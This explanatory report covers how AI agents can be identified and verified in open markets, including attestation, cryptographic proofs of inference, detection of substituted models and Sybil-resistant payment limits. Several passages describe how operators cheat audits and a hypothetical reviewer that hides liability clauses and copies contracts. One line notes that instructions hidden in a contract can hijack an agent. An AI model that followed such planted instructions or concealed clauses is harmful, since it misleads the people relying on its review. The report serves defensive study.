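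*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's personal agent, Muse, which had been appearing to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, also began signing requests around 12 October, although few of its requests carry a signature yet.

Web Bot Auth is already in use, but its standard is unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for it in October 2025. The group adopted the protocol as its own draft only on 1 September 2026, and the text can still change. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish an agent's purpose and expected request rate along with its keys, though these would still be the operator's own claims.

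Work on delegation is at an earlier stage. The IETF's OAuth group spent the autumn discussing how to adapt its permissions to agents, but Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard. An exploratory session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting also discussed how to trace delegated actions. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a basic ambiguity that came up there. An identifier in OAuth may refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, and people have not always been precise about which they mean.

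In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still gathering requirements. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), leaves open how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses. In November, NIST's demonstration project was still at the planning stage, according to the description of a conference talk, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

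Payment networks have moved faster, partly because banks already identify their customers and have procedures for disputed payments. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for agent purchases built on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for certain cards from two banks. The shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can each see that an agent made the purchase. Loosemore sees the payment schemes as a sign that signed permissions can work, but doubts the approach will carry over to benefits, health or housing.

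No comparable system exists for agents that strangers run on their own computers. Reid and colleagues find that the technical building blocks are mature but that no issuer of agent credentials is widely trusted. They also know of no reputation system in use that meets their requirements for resisting Sybil attacks.

### Privacy, small operators and the power of issuers

An agent's permission can reveal much more about a person than their browsing history does. Flanagan describes a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that saw the whole instruction would learn about the medical condition and the interview. If every service also received the same identifier for that person, the services could combine what they knew.

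Much of this exposure is avoidable. Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. The airline needs to see a spending limit and any medical requirement it has to meet, but not the reason for the trip. If a customer uses a different pseudonym with each service, the services can't match their records by identifier, but they can still match them easily if the customer gives the same delivery address.

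Websites also have a legitimate reason to tell users apart. If one customer of an AI company abuses a website, blocking the company's agent shuts out everyone else who uses it, including, in Cloudflare's example, people who just want to order pizza. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare's customers can now use a hashed user ID to act against a single user behind a shared agent. The hash hides the user's name, but websites could still track the user if they all received the same hash.

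A more private approach is PACT, which Cloudflare is developing with the makers of major browsers. Security World Market's *Cloudflare partners with browser firms on privacy protocol for internet* reports that PACT relies on services that already have a genuine relationship with a person, while keeping that information private. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, the design prevents anyone from using the resulting token to track users or reconstruct their browsing history.

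Pseudonyms protect privacy but reduce accountability. A registry can permanently block a pseudonym after a fraud, and because the person can't get another one there, whitewashing becomes much harder. But the victim can't sue a pseudonym, and the same person can still start afresh on another registry. Blocking the pseudonym is probably enough for a restaurant review, but a firm about to sign a contract with unlimited liability has good reason to insist on a named company.

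Reid and colleagues note that commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to do so for anyone else's. A small operator, such as a student who runs a good contract-review agent at home, could therefore be shut out of markets that require a credential. They mention Let's Encrypt as a possible model for a solution. This non-profit service made secure websites nearly universal by issuing certificates free and automatically.

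A free certificate for every agent would help the student prove control of a name, but a fraudster could collect thousands. An entry fee has the drawbacks Friedman and Resnick found. A free credential limited to one per person avoids both problems, because the student needs only one. It would still exclude people who lack the documents for enrolment or refuse to have their eyes scanned, so there would have to be more than one way to qualify.

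Whoever decides who qualifies still holds power. Cloudflare already requires operators to register their keys before it treats their traffic as verified, and Search Engine Journal points out that PACT would give the company more control over the infrastructure for agents. The demands on users could also grow. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* quotes a warning that once people can verify anonymous proofs, "what gets proven can expand", and says users might one day need a Google account to qualify.

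Blind signing limits this power somewhat. An issuer that never learns which pseudonyms belong to a person can't punish that person for what an agent did under one of them, though it can still refuse to enrol or renew someone. Accepting several issuers would let people refused by one enrol with another, but it would also loosen the limit on identities per person. If a registry accepts five issuers that don't compare their lists, one person can hold five identities there. Five is still far fewer than 212, and for most markets the looser limit is probably worth accepting to avoid depending on a single issuer.

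## Proving what software ran and what it did

Suppose the contract reviewer has a credential from a registered company. The planning agent can identify who is responsible for the reviewer, but it still can't verify what software the reviewer runs. The operator advertises a specialist program built on a large language model, but could be running a small general-purpose model.

The planning agent might want proof of four things: that the operator loaded the advertised program, that the advertised model wrote the review, that a particular action took place (such as looking up the supplier in a company register), and that the review is good. A label such as "verified agent" could refer to any of these, and evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, a computer can load the right program but then give it only half the contract.

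### A signed report from the processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide evidence of which program an operator loaded. The procedure is broadly similar across chip makers, though the details differ.

1. The chip maker builds a secret into each processor and certifies the public key that goes with it.
2. When the operator starts the program, the processor calculates a hash of the code it loads into the protected area. This hash is called a measurement.
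3. The program generates its own key pair inside the protected area, and the client sends a fresh random number.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, its firmware version, the random number and a hash of the program's public key.
5. The client checks the signature, the chip maker's certificate and the firmware version, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The client can then encrypt the contract so that only this program can read it. But the client needs a trustworthy source for the expected measurement. If the operator publishes the program's source code, and anyone can build exactly the same program from it, a validator can read the code and calculate the measurement. If the operator publishes only the measurement, a match shows only that the operator is running the program it chose to run.

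The report covers the program as it was when it started. To show that a particular model wrote the review, the program must also check a hash of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and sign each review with its own key. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VET Your Agent* that running a model inside protected hardware takes up to about 30 per cent longer. They note that such hardware can now handle leading language models.

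Nguyen and Husain tested how much software checks add to identity checks. In three of their simulated attacks, an attacker swapped an agent's model, replaced one of its tools or rewrote its instructions. The agent kept the same key and certificate, so it passed every identity check. Comparing the model, tools and instructions with approved versions stopped all three kinds of attack every time. Without that comparison, 0 per cent of the model swaps, 81 per cent of the tool replacements and 27 per cent of the instruction rewrites were stopped. But the comparison was ordinary code in the same simulation, and no hardware report supported its results. It also ran only once, when a request first entered the group of organisations, so it did not check agents that the request reached later.

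### Running the work again

A validator can also run the same model on the same contract and compare the results. This requires no special chip, but the validator needs the model's weights, which rules out most closed models. The computation also has to be repeatable. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that rounding in a language model's arithmetic depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the software and with how many requests the server processes together. A tiny difference can change one token (a word or part of a word), which can then change every token after it.

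Some schemes therefore accept approximate matches. In TOPLOC, which Solberg describes, the server sends fingerprints of the model's intermediate values, and a checker compares them statistically with those from its own copy of the model. The check has to tolerate the rounding differences that honest servers produce, so it may also accept a model that has been changed only slightly.

Having five validators repeat every job costs five times as much as running it once. "Optimistic" schemes avoid most of this cost by accepting a result unless someone disputes it within a set period. They need at least one honest challenger who has the weights and a reason to look. A validator can also re-run a random sample of past jobs. If the operator used a cheap model for a share e of them, the chance that a sample of n jobs includes at least one is

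1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If an operator uses a substitute model for 10 per cent of jobs, a random sample of 30 jobs has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The validator should choose the sample after the jobs have run, because an operator that recognises a test can use the real model for it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks a single run by sampling part of its computation. The server commits to all the intermediate values, so it can't change them later, and then reveals the ones along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves the whole computation, took 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B. The sampled evidence was larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. Checking one path can also miss a change elsewhere in the network.

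### Proving a model's computation with cryptography

Zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) lets an operator prove a model's computation to a client who has neither the weights nor any trust in the operator's hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights W. For each job it then proves that the output is

y = F(W, x, r),

where F is the model's computation, x is the input and r is a random seed used to choose among likely words.

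The proof system writes the whole run as a huge table of numbers and expresses the rules the table must obey as polynomials. A false entry produces a different polynomial from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points, so if the checker picks a random point from q possibilities, the false polynomial passes with probability at most d/q. Sable picks from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so one check at degree 100 would miss a false polynomial less than once in 2¹¹⁷ tries. A full proof combines many checks, and Solberg calculates an overall error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the interactive version.

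Sable is fast partly because it uses small numbers, but this creates a weakness. Its arithmetic starts again from zero at about two billion, so two sums that differ by exactly that amount look the same. An operator could exploit this to pass off a wrong result, so Solberg adds limits that keep every value within a single cycle.

The overhead of such proofs has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues estimated the overhead at 100 to 10,000 times the normal running time and considered such proofs practical only for small models. By November 2026, two systems, Sable and FlashProve, had made that estimate out of date. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to expose services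 that secretly substitute a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports its overhead as 70 to 95 times. The other details of FlashProve in the table come from Solberg, who built the competing system.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion |
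| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Time compared with an ordinary run | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 MiB | about 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | Every token of the reply, including random choices | One token by default |

Sable proved a run of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. That cost is trivial compared with a $400 contract review, but a 40-page contract might come to 25,000 tokens, more than either system handled in these tests. An agent that calls its model 50 times also needs 50 proofs.

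Sable and FlashProve both replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so their proofs apply only if the operator serves this altered version. Sable's version of one model picked the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to reveal a closed model, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve can check every token of a reply, but only by a looser standard, and it doesn't check random choices.

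In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid altering the model by proving that each operation on an ordinary server stayed within an allowed rounding error. This would suit commercial services better, but a test on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. Song has also not yet completed the argument that the faster version of the proof keeps the data hidden.

### What a remote service returned

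Many agents send prompts to a model run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and act on the replies. Grigor and colleagues designed the VET scheme for clients who don't trust the host, meaning whoever runs the agent's computer. A host can alter the prompts, call a cheaper model or write the agent's answer by hand.

In VET, an Agent Identity Document lists the agent's model, its tools and how to check each of them. The agent's identity is a hash of this document, so an operator can't replace the listed model without changing the identity. The client then needs evidence that the listed services gave the replies the host reports.

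An ordinary secure connection doesn't provide this evidence. The host and the server share the same session keys, so the host could forge a reply that seemed to come from the server. VET therefore adds a notary, which sets up the connection jointly with the host so that neither can complete it alone. Only the host can read the messages, but the notary signs a commitment to them. The host can later reveal the parts that matter to the client while hiding its password and private prompts. Grigor and colleagues call the result a Web Proof.

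The scheme assumes that the notary follows the rules and that the remote service behaves as advertised. A Web Proof can show that OpenAI's server answered a request for GPT-4o, but not that GPT-4o produced the answer. It would expose a contract reviewer whose operator promised GPT-4o and called a cheaper model, but not a model company that made the substitution itself.

In tests with short messages, a direct call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.80 seconds. With a Web Proof, the first message took 2.46 seconds and the 32nd took 6.61 seconds, because each request contains the whole conversation so far. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below three times, which is a little low for long conversations. By the 32nd message, four of the five models tested had exceeded that, and one took almost eight times as long as a direct call.

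Passing messages through a TEE was faster, at 1.97 seconds for the same model, but the client and host then depend on the hardware to keep the messages secret. The researchers' demonstration trading agent used a TEE for public market prices and Web Proofs for the model's decisions. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model's messages also went through a TEE.

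VET doesn't stop a host from asking the model the same question repeatedly and presenting only the answer it prefers. If the model recommends a particular trade in one run out of 20, the host needs about 20 attempts on average, and the proof for the chosen run is genuine. Sable limits this by deriving the random seed from a number that the client supplies, so repeating the run gives the same answer. VET also doesn't yet protect against a host that presents an old proof as new.

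### Who released an output, and at whose request

When the supplier dispute arises three years later, the firm will want to show exactly what the reviewer wrote. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes that the operator's server software hash each output and sign the hash along with an expiry time and a single-use number. The agent never holds the signing key, so someone who tricks the agent can't make it sign a false record.

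Liu and Yu's scheme also records who delegated the job. In simpler designs, only the hired agent's operator signs the link to whoever hired it, so a thief with that operator's key could falsely claim that a job came from a well-known bank. Liu and Yu require both operators to sign the link, which exposes the false claim unless the thief also has the bank's key. However, the delegation fails if the hiring operator is offline or doesn't respond. A thief with an operator's key can also still rewrite links between that operator's own agents.

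Liu and Yu's software accepted none of 27,000 altered records. They point out that this tests only whether the program applies its own rules to the kinds of alteration they thought of. In a small workflow with real agent connections and a local model, tasks took an average of 771 milliseconds without any records, 813 with both signatures and 826 with the simpler design. These differences may well be due to chance, since each version ran 30 tasks and the simpler design was slower than the one with both signatures. On three servers in separate Amazon data-centre zones, creating a record took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0.

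The scheme relies on honest server software and a registry that admits only authorised operators. In an open registry such as ERC-8004, strangers' signatures would look the same as those of vetted companies. An operator can also sign the output of a cheap model, because the signature shows who released the text, not which model wrote it. But the operator would find it hard to deny later that it sent the review.

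None of these mechanisms shows that a result is good. They also differ in what the client has to trust.

| Mechanism | What it can show | What the client relies on | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE report | This program started; with checks built into the program, this model produced this output | The chip maker and the machine's physical security | Up to 1.3 times |
| Re-running | This model produces this output from this input | An honest majority of checkers, or one honest challenger | One extra run per repeat |
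| zkML | The model with these committed weights produced this output | The cryptography and the software that checks it | 41 to 95 times in recent systems |
| Web Proof | This service returned this reply | The notary and the service | 1.2 to 7.9 times in tests |
| Signed output and delegation record | This operator released this output for that client | The server software, the keys and the registry | A few milliseconds extra |

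When an agent acts outside its computer, the most useful evidence of the action usually comes from the other party involved. A bank's signed receipt is more convincing evidence of a payment than an entry in the paying agent's own log.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A signed record is little use if the operator can delete it or replace it with another. An append-only transparency log makes such changes detectable. The log hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing any entry changes this final hash. To show that one entry is among a million, the log needs to supply only about 20 hashes, and a similar short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

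A dishonest log operator could still show one version of the log to clients and another to everyone else. Independent witnesses guard against this by signing the final hash and comparing what they received.

Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google developed after the DigiNotar break-in, uses such logs for website certificates. An issuer sends each new certificate to public logs and gets back signed promises to include it. Chrome and other major browsers reject certificates without these promises. A domain's owner can watch the logs and ask the issuer to cancel any certificate the owner didn't request.

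This system would not have kept the intruder out of DigiNotar, but it would have made the false certificate for Google difficult to use in secret. Browsers would have rejected the certificate unless it appeared in a public log, where Google could have found it much sooner than it did. A logged certificate would still have worked normally until Google noticed it and browsers stopped accepting it.

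A registry of agents could log each new identity and each new version of an agent's software in the same way. A bank could then watch the log for agents registered under its name. But nobody would watch for 212 invented clients, because nobody owns their identities. ERC-8004's public ledger already has this limitation. It accepted every rating from groups of suspicious reviewers, although it also preserved the evidence that let Xiong and colleagues find those groups.

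### Detecting a substituted model from outside

Most model services offer none of this evidence, so auditors try to recognise a model from its answers. They put the same question to the service and to a trusted copy many times, then compare how often each answer appears. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an earlier audit by Gao and colleagues found that a third of the services it tested for Llama, Meta's family of open models, deviated from the reference weights. A service can deviate without cheating, for example by openly using a compressed version of the model. *One Token Is Enough* identifies models from single-token answers. When asked for a random number, a language model gives some numbers more often than others, and these numbers differ from model to model.

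Detection is harder when a service substitutes the model only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested services that secretly answered 10 per cent of requests with another model. With 400 requests, the chance of detection was at least 96 per cent in 12 of 16 test settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the advertised model. Through one provider, 200 requests detected it 33 per cent of the time in one setting and 69 per cent in another; with 400 requests, the rates were 62 and 93 per cent. For long answers from the developer's own platform, the chance of detection never exceeded 7 per cent.

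A simple formula gives the number of requests an auditor needs. Say a service uses the substitute for a share ε of requests, and each substituted answer gives itself away with probability q. The chance that m requests all fail to reveal it is about e^(−εqm). To keep this chance below δ, the auditor needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applies this formula to a service that replaces a model's 16-bit weights with cheaper 4-bit ones. On a prompt with many plausible answers, q was 0.42, so 72 requests were enough to detect substitution on 10 per cent of requests about 95 per cent of the time. On a more predictable prompt, q was 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, so the test could not distinguish substitution from chance. The model tested was very small, and the results varied with the model and the prompt.

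An operator can also try to recognise audit questions and send them to the real model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods based only on outputs are often not very robust against realistic substitution. A hired agent is even harder to audit, because its operator's private instructions change its answers and the client has no reference copy to compare with them. At $400 per review, 200 requests would cost the planning agent $80,000. These methods are much more useful to a marketplace that monitors model services for many customers than to a client hiring a reviewer once.

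### When the chip's own key leaks

A TEE report is reliable only if the key that signs it stays secret. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use a device inserted between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with an older kind of memory, while TEE.fail also affects the latest protected hardware from Intel and AMD. Nvidia's protection for graphics processors relies on that hardware, so the researchers could defeat its reports too.

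*TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for countering physical attacks, traces the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to the same design choice. The processor encrypts its memory so that the same data in the same place always looks the same. Someone who can watch the encrypted traffic may therefore learn from its patterns, and fixing this requires new hardware. According to *TEE.fail*, chip makers promise protection even when an attacker has full control of the machine, but interpret this promise more narrowly. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, because AMD's protection was never meant to cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, and reported that the researchers recommend software changes, which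 are likely to be expensive.

The makers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre, where an outsider would struggle to install such a device. It is much less reassuring in a market for agents, where the client wants protection from the operator, who may keep the server at home. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argued months before TEE.fail that designers should account for physical access. A report from a genuine chip doesn't by itself show where the machine is, so a client also needs the data centre to confirm the location.

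Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret of an older AMD server processor. The processor derives its signing keys from this secret, so an attacker who has it can produce a valid report that lists the latest firmware. Updating the firmware after the secret has been extracted doesn't prevent this.

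An operator with a stolen signing key could run a small model on an ordinary computer and sign reports that name a large one. The client would see a valid signature, the right measurement and a fresh random number. If the large model is open, the client can reduce this risk by having a validator re-run a few past jobs, because forging a report doesn't make the small model's answers match the large one's. With a closed model, the client depends on the chip maker, the data centre and whatever an outside audit can detect.

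### True records of only part of what happened

Even an authentic record can mislead if the reader assumes it covers more than it does. Ghanem and Al-Bander put this as "integrity is not coverage". They cite measurements by a verification company that took fingerprints of pages at 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases, the software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A fingerprint of such a page is correct, and a protected processor could sign it, but it covers only the part the software read.

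The same company found 298 pages that had changed between visits, but 294 of them were still the same length. A monitor that recorded only length would have missed nearly all the changes, even though its records were accurate and tamper-proof.

A contract reviewer could make a similar mistake, or do the same thing on purpose. If its software cuts off every contract after 30 pages and the liability clause is on page 34, a zkML proof can still show that the advertised model processed those 30 pages correctly. To detect this, the client has to compare the hash of the input in the proof with the hash of the whole contract. The client should also check the end of the reply because, according to Solberg, a truncated reply passes as a complete one in FlashProve.

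Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. The reviewer, for example, would list the pages it read and the lookups that failed. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep this statement separate from their grade for evidence, because better protection against tampering doesn't make a record more complete. An operator can lie in the statement, but a specific claim to have read all 40 pages is easier to disprove than a record that doesn't say what was read.

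### A faithful report about harmful code

Suppose the contract reviewer's published program contains instructions never to mention liability clauses that favour one supplier and to send the operator a copy of every contract. The operator runs this program in protected hardware, and its measurement matches the published one. A validator that re-runs the job gets the same misleading review. A zkML proof of the model's computation is valid, the operator signs the output, and a public log preserves all of these records. The records are accurate, but the firm still signs a bad contract because the review left out the liability clauses.

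The TrojanPony skills, which did their advertised jobs while stealing passwords, could have passed the same checks. A TEE could have shown that a user's computer had loaded exactly the code the attackers published, but someone still has to read the code and recognise the theft, which most clients won't do.

Reading the code is also not enough when much of the behaviour comes from a model. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, note that engineers can formally verify a simple rule-based bot against its specification, but can't yet do so for a language model with 13 billion parameters. A reviewer's weights could lead it to overlook certain clauses, and no inspector would discover this by looking at the weights. An honest program can also go wrong because of its input. If the supplier hides instructions in the contract, the attested model may follow them.

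Attestation can still make evidence of quality more useful by tying it to a particular version. Say a validator tests the reviewer on 300 contracts with known faults and publishes the score together with the measurement of the program and the hash of the model's weights. The planning agent can then require a TEE report with the same two values before it sends the contract. If the operator has since switched to a cheaper model, the values won't match and the score no longer applies. If they do match, the reviewer is the same system the validator tested, though it may still miss the clause in this contract.

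## Limiting the influence of agents that cannot be identified

Some counterfeit agents will get through however carefully a registry checks identities, software and ratings. A buyer that can't identify them can still limit its total losses to them. The limit has to hold no matter how many agents a fraudster creates, which rules out most scores now in use.

### Why anyone can inflate a score that treats all identities alike

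Most reputation scores are symmetric, meaning that they depend only on who rated whom and how highly, not on the agents' names. Examples include a plain average and PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score can withstand Sybil identities.

Suppose an operator copies the whole registry, creating a new identity for every agent and reviewer, and has the copies rate each other exactly as the originals did. The two sets of ratings differ only in their names, so a symmetric score must give the copy of the top agent the same score as the original, even though the copy has never done any work. On Base, repeating all 122,798 ratings would cost about $330 at the median fee, plus the cost of registering the copies.

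An attacker rarely has to do that much. Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016) give a stronger version of the theorem. Even if each attacker may add only one identity, every symmetric score has cases where the extra identity improves someone's rank.

A score can avoid this problem by counting only trust that reaches an agent through a chain beginning with the buyer's own contacts. An operator can copy the buyer and all those contacts, but no chain leads from the real buyer to the copies. Cheng and Friedman showed that some scores of this kind resist Sybil identities.

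The drawback of personal scores is that two buyers can get different scores for the same agent, and a buyer without contacts gets none. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that no reputation system can be generally applicable, free of trusted parties and Sybil-resistant all at once. An average over everyone who has rated an agent is not Sybil-resistant, while a personal score is less generally applicable.

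Other systems use networks of trust to identify fake agents. They assume that honest parties have many links to one another and only a few to the attacker's identities. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Schoenebeck and colleagues found that attacks at the edge of the network defeat several of these methods. Honest newcomers also tend to be at the edge, because they still have few links. A limit on losses avoids this problem because it works without anyone deciding who is fake.

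### Maximum flow on a small trust graph

In a trust graph, each link records how much one party is willing to risk on another. Say a buyer risks up to $10 on A, and A risks up to $4 on B. B is a fraudster who invents a thousand agents and declares that it would risk $1 million on each of them:

buyer → $10 → A → $4 → B → $1,000,000 → each of 1,000 invented agents

The maximum flow from the buyer to an agent is the largest amount that can pass along the links without exceeding any of their limits. Here, the maximum flow to any invented agent is $4, because every route to it uses the link from A to B. In a larger graph with many routes, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the narrowest cut, which is the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal would separate the buyer from the agent. B can add any number of agents and links on its own side of the cut without increasing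 the cut's capacity.

That alone doesn't keep the buyer's total loss at $4. If the buyer checks each payment separately, it will find a flow of $4 to each invented agent, or $4,000 in total, so it also has to track capacity already in use. *Bazaar*, a 2011 design for online marketplaces from Post, Shah and Mislove, does this. When a buyer makes a purchase, Bazaar reduces the capacity of the links along the route by the price until the buyer reports whether the goods were satisfactory. After a $4 payment to one invented agent, the link from A to B has no capacity left for the other 999.

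Bazaar creates links between users from their successful sales, so users can defraud others only up to the value of their own valid transactions. Post and colleagues simulated it on 90 days of data from five categories of eBay's British site, covering more than 8 million auctions. Bazaar would have flagged over £164,000 worth of auctions that later received negative feedback, and would rarely have interfered with honest trade.

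The limit depends on the judgement of the honest parties who extend the links. Suppose A raises its link to B from $4 to $1,000 after B does several jobs well. The buyer's exposure rises only to $10, because the buyer still risks only $10 on A. But if 500 buyers each trust A with $10, B can now take up to $1,000 from them in total, up from $4. If B instead deceives the buyer into extending it a $1,000 link directly, a low limit on A's link to B no longer protects the buyer.

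Maximum flow also works better as a limit than as a ranking. According to Loiseau's slides, Sybil identities can't raise an agent's maximum flow but can improve its rank. An agent can also rise by lowering others' scores. Suppose agent B has a score of 4 and a competitor has a score of 6, of which 2 reach the competitor directly and 4 pass through B. If B withdraws its trust in the competitor, the competitor's score falls to 2 and B moves ahead. PathRank, which ranks agents by the length of the shortest route from the asker, prevents this because any agent on the shortest route to another already ranks ahead of it.

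### AgentValve: no payment without a route

*AgentValve*, published in October 2026, turns the limit into a rule for payments between agents. A buyer can pay a seller only if the trust graph has enough free capacity between them. Each payment goes through these steps:

1. The buyer's software, or a service it uses, searches the public graph for one or more routes to the seller.
2. A contract on the blockchain checks the routes. In a single transaction it then pays the seller and reserves the capacity on every link.
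3. The buyer gives feedback. Positive feedback frees the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth as much as the payment. Neutral feedback only frees the capacity, and negative feedback destroys it.
4. If the buyer gives no feedback by the deadline, anyone can have the contract treat it as neutral.

The first links come from the TrustRoots, a set of starting agents assumed to be honest. A new seller can buy a link from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, as long as the TrustRoot has budget left. A fraudster who wants $1,000 of exposure through a thousand new identities must therefore first pay $1,000 in fees.

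Malicious buyers can also attack the graph by routing payments through honest agents and then leaving negative feedback to destroy the trust between them. AgentValve limits this damage by capping route length. If routes have at most ten links, each dollar that attackers pay to honest agents can destroy at most nine dollars of capacity between honest agents. An attacker can also tie up capacity by withholding feedback until the deadline and then reserving the same route again. The AgentValve paper leaves that problem to later work.

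The researchers tested AgentValve on a graph of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, built from six months of Ethereum transactions. They attached up to 10,000 invented agents to parts of this graph. Under two simpler rules, which counted positive ratings or the money behind them across the whole market, exposure grew in proportion to the number of identities. Under AgentValve, exposure stayed the same. This shows that the limit works as intended, but the result was expected, because the researchers kept the links from the honest side fixed and the theorem predicts constant exposure in that case.

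The test of ordinary purchases is more informative. Of 100 sample purchases between connected agents, 44 per cent were impossible because no set of routes through the graph could carry the full price. Half of the purchases went through when each payment could use up to eight routes of up to ten links, but only 13 per cent did when it could use a single route of at most two links. In an artificial graph of 8,192 agents with six links each, AgentValve accepted 99 per cent of purchases when it could use two routes of up to ten links. The real graph had about 1.5 links per agent, so the design's usefulness depends on agents forming many more links.

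AgentValve guarantees a limit only on what honest buyers could lose at one moment, so their losses can add up over time. Suppose the buyer in the small graph pays B $4 for a bad contract review, doesn't notice the fault and leaves positive feedback. It now has a direct link of $4 to B as well as the route through A, so it can pay $8 next time. If this continues and the buyer always pays the maximum allowed, it will have paid $124 after five jobs. The AgentValve paper acknowledges that buyers may not notice a failure before the deadline and suggests different deadlines for different services. But no practical deadline would be long enough for a liability clause that causes a dispute three years later.

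### Anduin: ranking sellers by past payments

AgentValve controls whether a payment may go ahead, but a buyer first has to choose a seller. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether past payments alone can be used to rank sellers in a way that resists manipulation. The researchers work for Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most x402 payments. Their data covers 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, on 16 blockchains over 157 days. The median payment was one cent, whereas AgentValve's simplest payments cost between 4 and 21 cents to process on Ethereum. That cost hardly matters for a $400 contract review but rules out most of the purchases agents make today.

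Anduin looks for new sellers through the other customers of sellers the buyer already uses. Suppose a firm pays a translation service, and another customer of that service also pays a contract reviewer. These payments create a route from the firm to the reviewer through the translation service and its other customer. The amount each link can carry depends on past payments.

A fraudster can invent the other customer and have it pay the fraudster's own reviewer any amount, because the money comes back to the fraudster. But to complete the route, the invented customer must also pay the translation service, and the fraudster doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that if the fraudster spends $50 at sellers the firm already uses, the fraudster's reviewer can't score above 50, however many wallets the payments come from.

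They tested three versions of the score. Suppose the firm has paid the translation service $4. One other customer has paid the service and the reviewer $8 each, and a second has paid them $1 each. Strict maximum flow limits the total score to what the firm has spent, so the reviewer scores 4. The second version applies the $4 limit to each customer separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The third combines the two $4 limits into a shared limit of $8, all of which the first customer can use, so the score is 8.

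The researchers measured each method's quality by how often it gave the top rank to the new seller that a buyer went on to pay. They also calculated the minimum a simulated attacker would have to spend to get its own seller ranked first, or in the top 25, for every buyer in the test.

| Basis of the ranking | Actual next seller ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
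| Number of buyers overall | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Amount spent by buyers who share a seller | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of buyers who share a seller | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Separate allowances | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Pooled allowances | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

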